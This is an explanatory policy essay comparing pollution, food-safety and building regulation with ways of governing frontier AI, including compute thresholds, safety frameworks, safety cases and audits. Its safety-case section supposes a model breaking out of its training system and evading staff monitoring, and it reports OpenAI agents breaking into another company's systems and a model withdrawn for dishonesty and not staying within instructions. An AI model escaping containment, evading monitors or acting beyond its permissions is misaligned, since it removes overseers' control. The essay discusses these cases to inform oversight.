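2. **Give a reason that the Act recognises.** One is that the pollutant cannot pass through a chimney, vent or similar outlet built to emit or capture it, or that using one would conflict with another law. The other is that technological and economic limitations make measurement impracticable for that class of polluters.
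3. **Require steps that serve the same aim.** The substitute must be consistent with the Act's other requirements for reducing emissions. If EPA requires a piece of equipment, it must also require the firm to operate and maintain it properly.
4. **Accept an equivalent.** If a firm shows that another method reduces emissions at least as much, EPA must allow it.
5. **Return to a number when possible.** EPA must use a numerical standard whenever it becomes feasible to set and enforce one.

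A demolition site qualifies at the second step because its dust does not leave through an outlet where it could be measured. A power station's sulphur dioxide does not qualify, because a monitor can measure it in the chimney. Uncertainty about what level is safe is not a valid reason for a work rule either, so EPA cannot use one just to avoid the argument over cancer risk.

Courts enforce these conditions. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down some of EPA's standards for brick and ceramics kilns because they did not meet the Act's requirements for work rules.

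The rules for coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, fall between an emissions limit and a work rule. The ovens leak from many doors and lids, so Congress set limits that an inspector could check by counting leaks, including leaks from no more than 8 per cent of doors and 1 per cent of lids. It also told EPA to require workers to clean the doors and, if a particular sealing compound proved effective and affordable, to use it on them. The count of leaking doors is a proxy for emissions, since one bad leak may release more than several small ones, but the owner can easily see what to fix.

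### Counting the computation that trains a model

AI laws already set thresholds for the number of calculations used to train a model, which officials can check without testing the model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, and California's and New York's is 10²⁶. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's calculations per second are like the car's speed.

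A developer can estimate the total number of calculations by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the length of the training. Suppose it runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second but averages 40 per cent of that. The total is about 6.9 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

A developer has to reserve the chips and plan the training in advance, so it can make this estimate before the model exists, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. An auditor can later compare the estimate with the computing records.

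The total is useful only if it indicates what the model can do. For years it did, because models trained with more computation were generally better. But in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. OpenAI had not published the exact totals.

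The explanation lies in how developers divide computation between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. New methods that appeared around September 2024 made post-training much more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could now get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training needs to spend only $20 million on pre-training, instead of $200 million.

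Other models besides GPT-5 also suggested that the link between training computation and capability had weakened. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation, while the largest training runs were growing fivefold each year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform the best models from competing developers.

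Deciding what belongs in the total is also becoming harder. A large model can write training material for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the computation that trained the large one. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, these took most of OpenAI's computation in 2024. A threshold that counts only the final run excludes both the experiments and the large model's training.

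Epoch AI expected the GPT-5 exception to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much computation as pre-training. It predicted that GPT-6 would need more total computation than GPT-4.5. Even if the old trend returns, a fixed threshold will miss small models that catch up. Epoch AI found that abilities that first appear in the most advanced models are likely to be widely available within a year, including in models that people can run on a personal computer. A threshold may cover the first model that can plan a dangerous cyberattack but not a smaller one that can do the same a year later.

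### The threshold as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure of danger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California's governor vetoed a bill that used one, proposed two stages. The government would require tests of every model above the threshold, but restrict a model only if the tests found something dangerous. Without the threshold, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests of models that were very unlikely to be dangerous. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, often can't be applied until after a model is released.

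This is a good argument for using computation to decide which models to test. But the regulator still needs a reliable test at the second stage, so the original measurement problem remains, though for fewer models. Also, wetting asbestos directly reduces the harm, while using less computation to train a model makes it safer only if it also makes it less capable.

Transformer gave the example of a threshold set between the computation used for GPT-4 and the amount then expected for GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ calculations if it had followed the pattern of earlier versions. It actually took less than GPT-4.5's pre-training, so a threshold based on that forecast could easily have missed GPT-5.

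Legislators could include post-training in the total, which would help. They could also cover any model as capable as those above the threshold, as some versions of the vetoed California bill did. Transformer calls this second option "a bit of a fudge". It would also require someone to measure a model's capability to decide whether the model needs a capability evaluation.

### Safeguards an inspector could check

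The closest AI equivalent of requiring wet insulation is requiring specific safeguards. For example, a law could require a developer to encrypt a model's files, have two employees approve every copy, and keep a log of users' requests for six months. An inspector could check all three without knowing how dangerous the model was. For security, the EU's Code of Practice instead describes the attackers that a developer's defences must withstand, which someone could check directly only by staging a break-in.

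Section 112(h) gives a reasonable way to decide where such rules belong:

- **Cyberattacks:** The UK AI Security Institute already tests models on a simulated company network. A regulator that could require this test should keep a capability threshold, for the same reason that EPA uses numbers for chimneys.
- **Biological weapons:** No existing test covers the practical stages of an attack well, so the regulator could require specific safeguards now and replace them with a threshold when a good test exists.
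- **Models that anyone can download:** The developer can't see most of what people do with these. Like dust from a demolition, the use of the model has no outlet where anyone could put a monitor. Any required safeguard has to apply before release.

The comparison is weakest on whether the safeguards work. Everyone could see that water kept dust down, but a log of requests prevents harm only if someone reads it, recognises a dangerous request and stops the user. The Act's requirement for proper operation and maintenance would be especially useful here. A rule could require staff to review suspicious requests within a day, and outside testers to try regularly to get past the review.

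### Old rules, high costs and empty compliance

Prescriptive rules go out of date, so the Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its standards for hazardous pollutants at least every eight years. That would be far too slow for AI, because the largest training runs would be about 390,000 times larger after eight years if they kept growing fivefold each year. Annual review, which California requires for its definitions, is more realistic, though any fixed interval may miss a sudden change like the one in 2024.

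Prescription can also waste money. Graham criticised technology-based standards as economically inefficient. Two identical plants must buy the same equipment even if one is in a city and the other is miles from the nearest house. The equivalence clause lets a firm propose a cheaper method, but the firm must show that it works as well, which is hardest when nobody can measure the result. A wrecking company might compare foam with water on samples of insulation in a sealed room. A developer would find it harder to prove that an unusual security system was as good as the required one.

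Copying the best performers would also work less well in an industry with very few firms. For categories with fewer than 30 plants, the Act uses the average of the best five. If only five companies trained the most advanced models, the standard would be the average of the whole industry, so the required safeguards could be weaker than those of the most careful developer.

The most serious objection is that a firm can take every required step and still cause harm. Congress answered it in 1990 with the second review, which brings back the difficult question of how much risk is acceptable. But under the 1970 law that question came first, and people living near a factory could go without a federal limit on a toxic pollutant for as long as officials argued about its risk. Since 1990, EPA has had to set a limit first, and the factory must comply with it while officials argue about the remaining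 risk.

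## The third view: regulate how the firm manages risk

Meat can carry dangerous bacteria that an inspector cannot see or smell. Laboratory tests can find some of them, but the results may arrive after the meat has left the plant. Prescribing equipment doesn't work well either, because food can become unsafe in different ways at a plant that makes frozen pizzas than at one that minces beef. Since the late 1990s, US regulators have therefore required each meat plant to work out where its own food could become unsafe, and to write and follow a plan to prevent this. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place similar requirements on the largest AI developers.

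### When firms know more than the regulator

Coglianese and Lazer made the general case for such rules in *Management-Based Regulation*. They argue that any kind of rule would work if research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing. Officials could write an endlessly detailed list of required equipment, or measure every harm and charge the firm for it. In practice all of this is expensive, and a firm can usually find out more cheaply than officials how its actions cause harm. But the firm has little reason to pay for research that mainly benefits other people, or to tell the government what it learns, so a planning rule makes it do the research.

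Whether a government should use such a rule depends on how cheaply it can measure results and how much firms differ from each other and change over time. The table shows which kind of rule Coglianese and Lazer think could work in each situation. Food safety is their example, and the other placements apply their test to cases from zoning, air pollution and AI.

| | Firms are similar and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
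|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Performance or prescriptive standard (sulphur dioxide from power stations) | Performance standard (factory smoke under zoning) |
| **Results are expensive or impossible to measure** | Prescriptive standard (asbestos dust from demolition) | Management-based regulation (food safety, factory smells under zoning, advanced AI) |

Power stations have similar equipment that changes slowly, so Congress could have prescribed a device for them instead of limiting their measured emissions. Zoning appears twice in the table because a soap factory and a slaughterhouse have little in common, and an inspector could measure their smoke but not their smell. O'Harrow's suggestion that smelly industries submit detailed plans is close to the table's recommendation. Food plants differ even when they make the same kind of product. The US Food and Drug Administration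 (FDA) observed that no two juice makers use the same source of ingredients or the same processing technique.

Advanced AI belongs in the same category as food mainly because it changes so quickly. Only a few companies train the most capable models, but the methods they use one year may be a poor guide to those they use the next. The fit isn't perfect, since evaluators can already measure some hacking abilities. Coglianese and Lazer suggest applying the test separately to each part of a problem. A regulator might then require a plan only for the dangers it can't measure, such as biological weapons.

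### Plans for food and chemicals

The US rules for meat, poultry, fish and juice use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Suppose a plant sells cooked chicken. Its plan would have these parts (the temperatures are illustrative):

1. **Hazard analysis.** The plant draws a flow chart of what happens to the chicken after it arrives, and lists what could go wrong, such as Salmonella surviving the oven.
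2. **Critical control points.** It identifies the stages where it can remove or reduce a hazard. The oven is one.
3. **Limits.** It sets a value for each of these points, such as 74°C at the centre of the thickest piece.
4. **Monitoring.** It decides how to check the temperature, and how often.
5. **Corrective action.** If a batch comes out at 68°C, the plant must find and remove the cause, stop it from happening again and keep unsafe chicken off the market.
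6. **Records.** It writes all this down so that its own staff and government inspectors can check it.

The plant chooses the 74°C limit itself. It can start using the plan without government approval, although inspectors may later find the plan inadequate. Canada requires fish processors to get approval first. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also tests meat for bacteria, partly under a Salmonella standard that a court struck down in 2001.

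Chemical plants have similar rules. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), responded in 1992 with a rule on "process safety management". A firm that keeps more than a set amount of a dangerous chemical must work out what could go wrong in each process that uses it. It must also rank the processes by factors such as how many workers an accident could affect, and write operating procedures for normal conditions and emergencies. It must certify the procedures every year and audit its compliance every three years.

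EPA has a parallel rule to protect people outside the plant. For each process, the firm must write clear instructions on eight subjects, including the first start-up, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. EPA specifies the subjects, and the firm works out the right way to shut down its own reactor.

### Requiring a plan and requiring action

A law can require a firm to plan, to carry out its plan, or both. Coglianese and Lazer use the firm's incentives to work out which requirement is necessary. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm doesn't know *M* until it has planned, so it starts with an expected value, E(*M*). Without a law, it will plan if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and then act on the plan if *M* is positive.

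In their example, planning has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a change that saves the firm $1 million. E(*M*) is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning reveals a measure that costs the firm $2 million and benefits only the public, and that the government would force the firm to adopt it. E(*M*) falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. A law that makes firms carry out their plans therefore also has to require them to plan and let officials see how they planned.

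Under Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act, firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must plan how to use less and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but they don't have to follow it. The state expects many of the changes to save money. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified.

Food plants have less reason to act voluntarily because it is hard to trace an illness to one plant, so the law requires them both to make a plan and to follow it. The same probably applies to AI developers, because a safeguard that delays a profitable model costs the developer money, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were in danger.

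### What happened after firms had to plan

The early results for food were encouraging. USDA found that Salmonella was about 10 to 60 per cent less common in meat after the new rules than before, depending on the product. Between 1996 and 2001, the combined incidence of illness from seven kinds of bacteria that the US government tracks fell by 23 per cent.

The evidence for other industries was less clear. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA's rule took effect only halfway through that period. Massachusetts reported that firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41 per cent between 1990 and 1999, and that toxic emissions fell by 87 per cent, but many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these before-and-after figures do not control for other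 causes.

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in the fourteen states that had adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals and pollution prevention with changes elsewhere. Plants subject to the laws reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, and plants report their own releases, but this comparison is much better evidence than one state's before-and-after figures.

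Bennear could do this study because plants report their toxic releases in pounds every year. AI-assisted biological attacks are far too rare to provide the data for such a study. The best evidence that planning rules work therefore comes from a harm that researchers could measure, and applying it to AI means assuming that planning also helps when they can't measure the harm.

### Developers' frameworks as plans

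A frontier safety framework has much the same parts as a food-safety plan. Its list of dangers corresponds to the plan's hazard analysis, its capability thresholds to the limits, its evaluations to the monitoring, and its safeguards to the corrective action. The three state laws require large developers to follow these frameworks, just as food plants must follow their plans.

The comparison with food safety is weakest on the limits that firms set. Food scientists know what temperature kills Salmonella, so the effect of a plant's 74°C limit is known, but nobody knows how a model's score on a biology test relates to the chance of an attack.

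Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law should also define its coverage by firm. It might cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, instead of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier.

They agree with the common criticism that training computation is a poor guide to what a model can do, and add practical problems with counting it. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so a law has to say whether the repeated work counts. A model covered by the law might also help discover a better design for a second model, which then needs too little computation to be covered. States could answer these questions differently, and developers could arrange their training to stay just below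 the threshold.

Some dangers also come from the company as a whole. An employee might sabotage an internal safety system, or a thief might steal research secrets that would help a rival build a powerful model. A rule about one model's properties could miss both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, at least for now, may be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. They think rules that cover the whole company do this best.

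The proposal settles only which companies the law covers. A government could cover firms based on their spending and still strictly limit what their models can do. California's revenue test already works partly this way. But a threshold based on firm size misses a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, and this becomes more likely as training methods improve.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

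*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what twelve developers had promised in their safety frameworks. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for the highest possible standard. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers each scored different criteria, and two others checked the scores.

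In the 2026 revision of the study, Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent. A developer that copied the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best framework on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
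| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, including setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Developers could copy much of their governance from banks and nuclear plants, which have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that analysing AI risk may require methods that do not exist yet. If so, a planning rule still requires the developer to solve the measurement problem in its plan. All twelve developers scored below 25 per cent for stating, in terms that an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. They did much better on procedure, where ten scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

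These scores rate written promises. A developer could set a threshold far too high and still get credit for having one, and another might be more careful in practice than its framework suggests. Breaking a promise doesn't lower the score. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, as the study discloses.

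Two developers revised their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research. Its new version referred only to "historical rates", which are much harder for an outsider to check. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

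### Anthropic rewrites its own standard

Anthropic gave its reasons when it changed its framework in 2026. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

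Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations describe the strong case for safety that a developer should make when a model reaches each capability threshold. Anthropic said it could not commit to following them unilaterally. It kept a duty to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as those that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one:

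- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

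The company's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do leading safety research. Anthropic also wrote that it could not yet say in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of future safeguards had proved too rigid. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that the threshold had been crossed, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

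Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. In a second article, he wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company might barely reduce the total risk. But it also supports a rule that binds every developer, and Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its recommendations would probably be for outside bodies to oversee all the leading developers. The new policy also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and openly grade its progress towards its safety goals. An outside expert must now review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version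 leaves out important information.

Who can make such a change matters most to a regulator. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. Nobody outside this structure has to agree. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said rushed testing produced worse results, which is plausible, but a firm under someone else's standard could not have moved the deadline itself. Some revisions tighten the policy, such as an April 2026 update that allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

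The rewrite does not show that California's law has failed, because the policy is voluntary and Anthropic addresses the state's requirements in a separate compliance framework, published in December 2025. But a developer can also revise that kind of framework without the state's approval, so a legally binding promise could disappear in much the same way.

### Can an inspector judge a plan?

The most obvious objection to management-based regulation is that a regulator who can't measure the result may not be able to recognise a good plan either. Coglianese and Lazer concede this, and the early food inspections support it. USDA had inspectors at every meat plant it regulated, but their experience was in looking at and smelling carcasses. They could check whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said reviewing all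 their plants' plans might take up to five more years.

The FDA inspected fish processors only once a year and usually looked at one type of product. In about half of these inspections, the plant wasn't making that product, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. If a firm knew about a hazard that was expensive to fix, it could leave the hazard out of its plan, and the inspector would probably never find it.

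When USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 of them and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. These results showed that trained reviewers could find faults in a plant's plan, such as an overlooked hazard, without knowing how many customers would fall ill. But USDA had too few people who could do this.

Coglianese and Lazer reply that an imperfect planning rule can still be worth having, because the alternatives may be no better when nobody can measure the result or prescribe one solution for every firm. They also suggest ways to make plans harder to fake, such as punishing firms for false data, protecting whistleblowers and taking some measurements independently. Outside auditors could add expertise, but an auditor the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

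This reply works better for some faults than for others. A competent reviewer can see that an AI developer has no plan for the theft of its model, or has left itself free to ignore a test result. Stelling and colleagues found many such gaps using only published documents. But while a food inspector can look up the right cooking temperature, a reviewer can't look up the right threshold for a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A framework could cover every subject on the reviewer's list and still set its most important threshold at the wrong level.

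AI regulators have an advantage over food and chemical regulators because they have fewer firms to oversee. OSHA's rule covers more than 25,000 facilities, too many for officials to approve every plan in advance. There are only five to ten leading US AI developers, so a government could read each framework before it took effect and require approval for any change that weakened it. A developer could then drop a promise to pause only by persuading an official that the change was justified, and the official would need to know enough about AI to refuse. Coglianese and Lazer think early involvement is most useful when officials find it hard to specify in advance what an acceptable plan looks like, which is true of AI.

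## The fourth view: let qualified experts judge each case

When no test can settle whether a building or an AI model is safe enough, a government can ask qualified people to weigh the evidence and decide. New Zealand relied on such judgements to approve new buildings in the 1990s, and thousands of homes leaked and rotted. AI companies and lawmakers have started to set up similar arrangements, in which developers argue that a model is safe and outside auditors check their claims.

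### When a judgement is better than a number

In fire safety, officials have been reluctant to set a limit on the number of deaths a building design may be expected to cause. May cites a survey of officials who help write US building codes in which only 20 per cent felt comfortable specifying an acceptable loss of life. The National Fire Protection Association's performance-based code does not specify one. Engineers evaluate a design against eight fire scenarios, and someone then judges whether the building does well enough, so the engineers' expertise in effect sets the standard.

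A precise number can also be misleading. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's result of 1.97 in Anthropic's small laboratory-protocol trials was just below the company's threshold of 2. An official bound by the threshold would have to treat the model as safe. A panel of biologists could say that the trials could not distinguish 1.97 from 2.1, look at which steps people still got wrong, and ask for the extra safeguards anyway.

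Supporters of discretion add that a numerical rule also depends on judgement, because somebody chose the test, the people who took it and the figure of 2. They think it is better to make the judgement after seeing the evidence, and to give reasons that other people can challenge. But this makes decisions less predictable, since two competent panels may disagree about the same model and a developer can't know in advance what either will decide.

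### How a safety case works

The usual way to organise such a decision is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator makes a claim, gives an argument for it and supports each step with evidence.

Suppose a developer wants to continue training a model that can use software tools. It claims that the model will not damage any computer outside the company during training. Its safety case might have three parts (the figures are invented):

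1. The model cannot reach the internet. As evidence, the developer reports that testers tried 200 times to break out of the training system and failed every time.
2. If the model did get out, staff would stop it before it did any damage. As evidence, the developer reports that it staged 500 escapes, and that staff caught and stopped 490 of them in time.
3. Damage would require both protections to fail at once, which is very unlikely.

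An assessor's job is to look for weaknesses in this. Even with no successes in 200 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent, and staff missed 2 per cent of the staged escapes. If the two protections fail independently, as many as 3 attempts in 10,000 could succeed without anyone stopping them. The assessor would then ask how many times the model might try, because an automated system could make 10,000 attempts in one training run.

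The assumption of independence may also be wrong, because a model clever enough to get through the network may be clever enough to avoid the monitoring. The assessor would want to know who made the 200 attempts. If the testers were less capable than the model will be at the end of its training, their failure is only weak evidence that the model would fail.

After this the assessor can accept the case, reject it or accept it with conditions, such as stopping the run at the first sign of an attempted escape. A safety case requires more of the developer than a planning rule does, because the developer must show that its planned measures will be enough as well as describe them. But the safety case doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, so someone still has to decide whether 3 in 10,000 is too high.

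### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Nimrod Review (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger of fuel leaking onto a very hot pipe. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

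Defenders of the method reply that this safety case was incompetent and that a competent one would have saved the crew. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter so that people would use them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage readers from assuming that the system was safe.

This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't explain why the independent adviser failed to stop a bad safety case. An operator writes a safety case to show that its system is safe, so it has little reason to dwell on evidence that it isn't. Unless someone has the job of finding that evidence and gets credit for it, a reviewer may only check that the document is complete.

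### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced a system that an official review had called inefficient and expensive to comply with. The new building code set performance requirements and let builders choose materials and methods. Wall cladding generally had to last at least 15 years and structural framing at least 50. Approvers could not observe how long either would last when they approved a building, so they had to predict it.

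The Act created the Building Industry Authority to work out how to verify compliance and to publish "acceptable solutions", designs that counted as meeting the code. A builder who wanted to use a different design had to convince either the local council or a private certifier, whichever the owner chose, that it would perform as required. If a private certifier approved the building, the council had to accept the certificate. According to May, the Act specified no requirements for inspecting buildings during construction.

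Builders used this freedom to put up apartments and expensive houses with cladding panels and synthetic stucco that let water in. Signs of the problem appeared in the mid-1990s. Official investigations later found that there was no approved method of checking whether such walls would keep water out, and no adequate system for certifying proprietary cladding. Councils and certifiers could not judge the new designs but approved them anyway. Many certifiers had too little training, and the Authority had not vetted them properly.

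Competition made this worse. Some councils were lenient with builders to attract development. Developers could choose a lenient town, then choose between its council and a private certifier, so a strict approver risked losing business to a lax one. May calls the result a race to the bottom.

Reports at the time suggested that up to 18,000 homes might be affected. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the most likely number was about 42,000 and the cost NZ$11.3 billion. Some large building firms went into receivership. Insurers stopped covering certifiers, and many certifiers had to close because they needed insurance to operate.

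The Building Act 2004 abolished the Authority, moved its work to a government department and required the bodies that approve buildings to obtain accreditation. Licensing of builders followed. Owners sued councils as well as builders, and a council that was only partly at fault could have to pay the whole bill if the builder had gone out of business. In August 2025 the government announced that it would make each party pay only for its own share of the damage.

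The performance standard was probably not the main cause. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble with cladding under more prescriptive codes. Vancouver banned that type of construction until Canada updated its code, and US code writers revised their requirements. May thinks the problem would have arisen in New Zealand under the old rules too, but that officials would very likely have caught it before it became a crisis. Both official inquiries supported keeping the performance-based approach.

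A government that wants experts to judge a new technology needs some way to recognise them. New Zealand's certifiers weren't experts, so a supporter of expert judgement can fairly say that the country never tried it. But the Authority had approved them as competent, and it took years of leaks to show that they were not.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. OpenAI made the proposal after its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. It said the documents would ideally amount to safety cases, but called this an aspiration. It doubted that they could be as rigorous as those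 for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each new level of capability.

The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn published a detailed account of the guidelines, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The safety case has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. The decision then goes through several steps:

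1. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
2. The team doing the training has to respond to the report.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
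5. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly discovered security hole, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is a good response to the Nimrod Review because it makes someone responsible for raising doubts. The separate vetoes also help, because one worried reviewer can stop the run without persuading the others. But all of these people work for OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has a vote. Whoever writes the dissent report has to criticise colleagues whose project may be worth a great deal to the company.

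Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's internal judgements can go against a release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not have been good for users, so the company may also have had commercial reasons. A model that customers wanted but the safety team did not trust would be a harder test of OpenAI's judgement.

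The guidelines also leave out much that a regulator would care about. They cover reinforcement learning but not the release of a finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, and said a model needed a safety review to move from research to employee use and then to outside customers. OpenAI's internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This makes the judges somewhat separate from the training team, but it gives outsiders no way to challenge a decision.

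### What an AI auditor would do

Outside auditors could supply the missing independence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. They want audits to cover the whole company, since a model can cause harm before its release and a thief can steal it from a poorly secured server.

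They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only level 4 would let an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

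These levels describe the quality of the audit rather than the safety of the model, so an auditor could establish with great confidence that a company had followed a reckless policy. Several people who worked on the proposal were also at organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, but their employers could gain from a rule requiring more of it.

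Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California's legislature passed two bills on the subject in 2026. As they went to the governor, Lehane (2026) endorsed both on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules on their independence, transparency and accountability. OpenAI would prefer federal requirements, with the same standards for assessors everywhere.

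In 2025, Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the case for regulating AI by company, proposed a more ambitious version called "private governance". The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but it would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. These specialist bodies could update their standards much faster than a legislature, and could pay for expertise that governments struggle to hire.

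New Zealand's certifiers are a warning for this proposal. If developers can choose among certifiers, a strict one may lose customers. The government could withdraw a lax certifier's authorisation, but only after noticing the problem, and New Zealand's Authority did not notice in time. Protection from lawsuits would also remove one way injured people can expose a bad certificate. The proposal would therefore need a government body with enough expertise to repeat some of the certifiers' work. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

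### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues want to keep paying clients from influencing audits. They propose that auditors disclose financial relationships, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it has audited. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

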